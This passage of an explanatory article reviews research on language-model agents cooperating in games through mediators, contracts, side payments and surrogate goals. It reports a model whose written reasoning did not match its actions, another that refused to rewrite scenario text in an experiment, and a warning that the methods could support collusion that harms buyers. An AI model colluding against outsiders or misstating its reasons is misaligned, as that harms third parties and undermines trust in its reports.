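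**Changing partners.** Cooperation fell from 59% under repetition to 32% or less when partners changed. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. The longer record led to worse results, although in theory it should help. In the prisoner's dilemma with the short record, average payoffs also fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9. A self-interested agent should care more about its reputation when it expects more rounds, so these models probably reasoned poorly about reputation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

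The agents were fairly good at designing the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the mediators they proposed made it an equilibrium for both agents to delegate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good for an agent as keeping its points, whatever the others did. The agents vote on the proposals, so one good proposal is usually enough. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

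Contracts can also leave a user worse off than if none had been available, because a contract can move any amount between users and an agent may sign one carelessly. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point that each player gets when nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's figure is very uncertain (±0.62).

**Selection.** Users might drop models that earn little. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps in which models with higher payoffs gained share. Without added rules, selection drove out the more cooperative agents, and payoffs fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drove out agents that defected or failed to use the rules, and cooperation rose to nearly 100%. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen was among the best performers at first but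 ended up second-worst, as the mix of models around it changed. (The researchers could not run this test for reputation, where payoffs don't come from separate match-ups.)

Selecting among six existing models is a limited test because none of them was built to exploit the rules. An agent trained to write misleading contracts, for example, might produce a different result.

The researchers also ran a stag hunt, where the good outcome is already an equilibrium. Reputation with the short record did best, averaging 4.96 out of 5, compared with 3.67 without added rules. Contracts did worst of the added rules, at 4.33, because GPT-4o and Qwen still struggled. A visible record may be enough when agents only need to expect each other to cooperate, and a contract may then only add a step that weaker models can get wrong.

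### The reasons the agents gave

To see why agents cooperated, the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the agents' written reasoning into 15 categories, leaving out the version of Gemini that gave no reasoning. Under each of the added rules, the most common reasons included maximising the agent's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. This fits the purpose of the rules, which is to make cooperation benefit self-interested agents.

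Agents often mentioned trust or influencing the other player under repetition and reputation, but rarely under mediation or contracts, where a single decision determines the outcome. Under reputation, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players, and none cited reciprocity, which means returning good for good and bad for bad. This may be why the reputation records had so little effect.

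An agent's written reasons don't always match what it does. In some cases, GPT-4o worked out that an action was dominant but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

### What the rules require and who could lose

| Rule | What it requires | Who outside the game could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Agents that see each other's past actions and expect to meet again | Buyers, if the agents are sellers that keep prices high |
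| Reputation | A shared record that agents can't forge or escape by changing their names | People whose past dealings the record exposes |
| Mediation | A published plan that the mediator cannot abandon | People the plan ignores, such as residents of a street that a routing service fills with cars |
| Contract | Actions that a platform or court can verify, and payments that it can collect | Buyers, if firms pay one another to produce less |

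Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion. The rules apply equally to two shops that share useful information and two firms that agree on a price. The same strategy of cooperating until somebody defects can sustain either arrangement.

### A mediator that doesn't punish

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator that defects for a lone delegator protects that agent's user. In larger games, punishing those who don't delegate can hurt everyone. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a restaurant-booking platform. If one diner refuses to delegate, a punishing mediator sends all the others to the restaurant that diner chose, so everyone has trouble getting a table.

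They proposed a gentler design, the Pareto mediator. Each agent submits an action and says whether it delegates. If fewer than two delegate, nothing changes. Otherwise the mediator works out what each delegating agent would have got from the submitted actions, and looks for new actions that raise the delegators' total without leaving any of them below that level. If both of Ana's and Ben's agents delegate, the payoffs become:

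| | Ben's agent submits "cooperate" | Ben's agent submits "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent submits "cooperate" | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ana's agent submits "defect" | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the last cell has changed. If both agents delegate and submit "defect", the mediator cooperates for both. An agent that delegates and submits "defect" never gets less than it would by defecting on its own. McAleer and colleagues prove more generally that, with two players, delegating an action is always at least as good as taking it directly. But it is still an equilibrium for both agents to defect without delegating, since neither gains by delegating alone.

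With three players, free-riding can return if the mediator doesn't punish it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each have 1 point to keep or put in a pot that doubles before they split it equally. If all three agents delegate to the mediator, it has all of them contribute, and each user gets 2. If Ana's agent doesn't delegate and keeps her point, the mediator still has Ben and Carl contribute, because that gives each of them 4/3 instead of 1. Ana then gets her own point plus 4/3, or 7/3, which is more than the 2 she gets when her agent delegates. A punishing mediator would have kept Ben's and Carl's points out of the pot, leaving Ana with 1.

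A punishing mediator gives agents a stronger reason to delegate, but it's a poor choice while some agents are still deciding whether to do so. In McAleer and colleagues' simulations, which used simple learning programs, the punishing mediator performed worse as the number of players or actions grew, and few agents delegated to it in games with many actions. The Pareto mediator achieved much higher total payoffs. When its information about the agents' preferences was wrong, they stopped delegating, and the group did better than under a central planner with the same information.

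The Pareto mediator needs the delegators' payoffs and everyone's submitted actions, while the mediators in Tewolde and colleagues' tests receive only the number of agents that have delegated. The Pareto mediator's guarantee covers only those who delegate, so it may make them better off at the expense of a user who doesn't delegate or someone outside the game.

### Payments promised before play

Tewolde and colleagues' contracts needed every agent's signature. Without that requirement, the power to make binding promises can reduce welfare, as Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate the problem with a version of chicken:

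| | Ben's agent swerves | Ben's agent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Ana's agent goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best total is 3, when Ana's agent swerves and Ben's goes straight. But suppose Ana's agent makes a binding promise to pay Ben 20 in that outcome. Swerving would then leave Ana with −19 if Ben's agent goes straight, so going straight becomes dominant for her agent. Ben's agent has to swerve, and the payoffs are 2 for Ana and 0 for Ben. Ana has used the promise to commit her agent to going straight, so she never pays the 20, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

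Geffner and colleagues' remedy is to make promises small and gradual. In each stage, every agent may promise payments, up to a cap, if particular outcomes occur. The promises are binding and visible to everyone. If all the agents agree to another stage, they continue. Otherwise they play the game with the promises made so far.

Suppose a joint project is worth 10 to Ana but costs Ben 3. If both agents stay out, both users get 0. If only one joins, both users lose 2. Staying out is the only equilibrium, although the project would give the two users a combined gain of 7. If Ana's agent could make a single promise of any size, it would need to offer Ben only 1 to make joining a best response for his agent when Ana's joins. Ben would then get −2, which is worse than the 0 he gets without the project.

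With a cap of 1 per stage, the agents can instead follow a plan in which Ana's agent promises 1 more in each of six stages. The project gives Ana 4 and Ben 3. If either agent departs from the plan, both stop and stay out. This threat keeps working because no single stage changes the payoffs enough to make staying out unstable.

The general theorem applies to any finite game with an equilibrium that survives small changes in the payoffs. If the cap is small enough, the agents can reach the highest possible total and divide it in any way that gives each user more than that equilibrium does. For example, the two cars can split up and share the total of 8 equally. If the agents can only promise to destroy their own money, they can still support any outcome that is better for everyone than the original equilibrium.

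The agents still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and each user wants a larger share. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split, and argue that rational players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives agree. The copies that crowded onto one road are a reason to doubt that language models do the same.

These payments need an enforcer that can see which outcome occurred, and a currency that all the users value. Like contracts, they can also hurt outsiders such as buyers.

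A regulator can also set the payments itself. In the search game, suppose each user pays the other 4 for every search per minute above 3, and receives 4 for every search below it. Ana's payoff becomes 6x − x², which no longer depends on Ben's agent and peaks at x = 3. Both users get 9 instead of 5, and no money changes hands in equilibrium. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) study such transfers in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, requiring that they balance the regulator's budget and leave nobody below their original payoff. They find that giving one participant's welfare more weight can make it impossible to help anyone. The regulator also has to observe every participant's choice.

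### Changing the agents' instructions

The designs so far all aim at a particular better outcome. A safe Pareto improvement has a more modest aim, which is to change the agents' instructions so that every user does at least as well as under the old ones, however the agents would have played. For example, two countries that would otherwise go to war over territory could tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, with odds equal to each side's chance of winning the war. Each side can see that it prefers the lottery to war without knowing those odds.

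*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) explains how to compare games without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach. Suppose a platform can have two agents play either ordinary chicken or a version in which it doubles every payoff and adds 4. If the agents play both versions the same way, the second is better for both users whatever the outcome, and even a crash gives each user 4 instead of 0. The argument relies on the assumptions that agents play games with the same structure in the same way and that removing a strictly dominated action makes no difference.

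The first assumption is doubtful for language models because Tran and Yu found that merely rescaling the money in a pricing game usually changed how open-weight models played. An improvement that is safe for ideal players may therefore not be safe for these agents.

**Renegotiating a failed deal.** *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time for their users, Ana and Ben. Slot 1 gives Ana 3 and Ben 1, slot 2 gives Ana 1 and Ben 3, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own user's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

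Under the proposed remedy, each assistant runs a program that can read the other's code. The program first works out what would happen if both assistants followed their usual instructions. If they would miss the meeting, and both programs specify the same fallback, they choose the fallback instead. With slot 3 as the fallback, each user gets 1 instead of 0, and any deal they would have reached anyway is unaffected.

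Ana's willingness to compromise shouldn't weaken her position, even if Ben knows about it. He gains nothing by holding out for slot 3, because it gives him only 1, which is no more than he would get by accepting slot 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about players' beliefs, each player will be willing to renegotiate at least to the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which is 1 for each user here. One assumption is that the other side won't punish an agent just for being willing to renegotiate.

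This guarantee sets only a minimum, and it covers only the case where the usual instructions stay the same. Since a failed deal now does less harm, Ana and Ben might both tell their assistants to insist more often. They could then end up in slot 3 every time, with a total of 2, when one of them might otherwise have given way for a total of 4.

The theory also requires programs that can read and verify each other's code, which language models from two different companies cannot currently do. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention published conditional commitments, such as contracts that run on a blockchain, as a more realistic version. The guarantee doesn't cover anyone who isn't negotiating, such as a colleague who has to attend the meeting and can't make slot 3.

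### Surrogate goals

Changing an agent's instructions might prevent serious harm when someone makes a threat. Suppose Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal by telling it to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her harming him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She loses nothing by switching, because the new threat costs her the same to carry out and the agent is just as likely to give in. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

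The surrogate goal works only if Alice can see that the agent really has it. Even then, she is indifferent between the two threats and may still choose the harmful one. Bob could discourage that by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to harmful threats. But if Alice didn't know about the surrogate goal, he would have changed how his agent handles harmful threats without gaining anything.

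Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can follow such an instruction. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, a matching threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. An ideal agent would give in to the first two equally often and ignore the third. The researchers compared four methods:

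- A prompt that explains the surrogate goal.
- Fine-tuning, which trains the model to respond to threats to burn money as it responds to ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure that runs the model in separate sessions. The first session detects a threat to burn money, the second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and the third responds to the rewritten version without knowing that anything has changed.
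- The same procedure with a model trained to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedures came close to treating the two kinds of threat alike, while the prompt did much worse. The three-step procedures also had the fewest side effects. A model with a surrogate goal should not start protecting money from fire when nobody is making a threat, so the researchers tested 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons. The three-step procedures changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuned models and more than 10 for prompted models that answered without reasoning first.

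The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, all several generations old, and the researchers had to adjust the prompts before testing. Some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, and others gave in to pointless ones. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite many of the threats, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A larger gap is that no agent in the experiment played Alice, who makes the threat. The experiment tested how the threatened agent responds, but not whether a threatening agent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat, which is how Bob benefits.

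Surrogate threats are also complicated by their effects on other people. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an ordinary threat may involve a third party whom the surrogate version leaves unaffected, so it isn't always clear which surrogate threat counts as equivalent. And if Bob's agent gives in, Bob leaves the market and his customers lose a seller, whichever threat Alice made.
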